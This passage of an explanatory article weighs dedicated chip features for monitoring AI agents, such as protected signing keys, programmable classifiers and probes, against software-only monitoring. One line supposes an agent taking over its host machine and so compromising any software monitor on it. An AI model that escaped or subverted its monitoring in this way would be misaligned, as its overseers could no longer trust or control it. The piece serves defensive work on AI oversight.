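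Control by a single supplier raises a similar concern. Futurum Group points out that if businesses adopt OpenShell as their standard, Nvidia will control the boundary around agents built on its competitors' models. Cloud companies have their own tools for running agents, and Futurum Group expects the next year to show whether they can catch up.

### Whether general hardware and good software are enough

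Some engineers may doubt that chips need special safety features, and a good deal of evidence supports that view. Probes already run on ordinary GPUs with little loss of speed. The confidential-computing fixes were made in software, and OpenShell can run on processors from several manufacturers. Baker and colleagues note that some network taps and power sensors could be added to existing machines, including those with insecure chips.

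Predicting how a chip will be used is also difficult. Huffman gives the example of the GPU, which Nvidia designed for graphics and researchers later used to win an image-recognition contest. A safety team that had asked for a circuit to run one kind of SAE might find that its developers had moved on to another method by the time the chip arrived. The useless circuit would then take up space for years, whereas programmable hardware could run the new method immediately.

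These arguments are strongest for a developer that monitors its own models and trusts its own machines. They are weaker if an agent may take over the host, because any software on that host is then at risk. They fail for a verifier who needs signed evidence, because software can't make up for a missing protected key.

Designers can meet both concerns by building general abilities into the hardware and letting software determine what to detect. A protected key can sign any kind of report, a programmable processor on the data path can run both current and later classifiers, and spare memory can hold either a probe or a guard model. This hardware is still useful if the monitoring team guesses wrong about which methods it will use.
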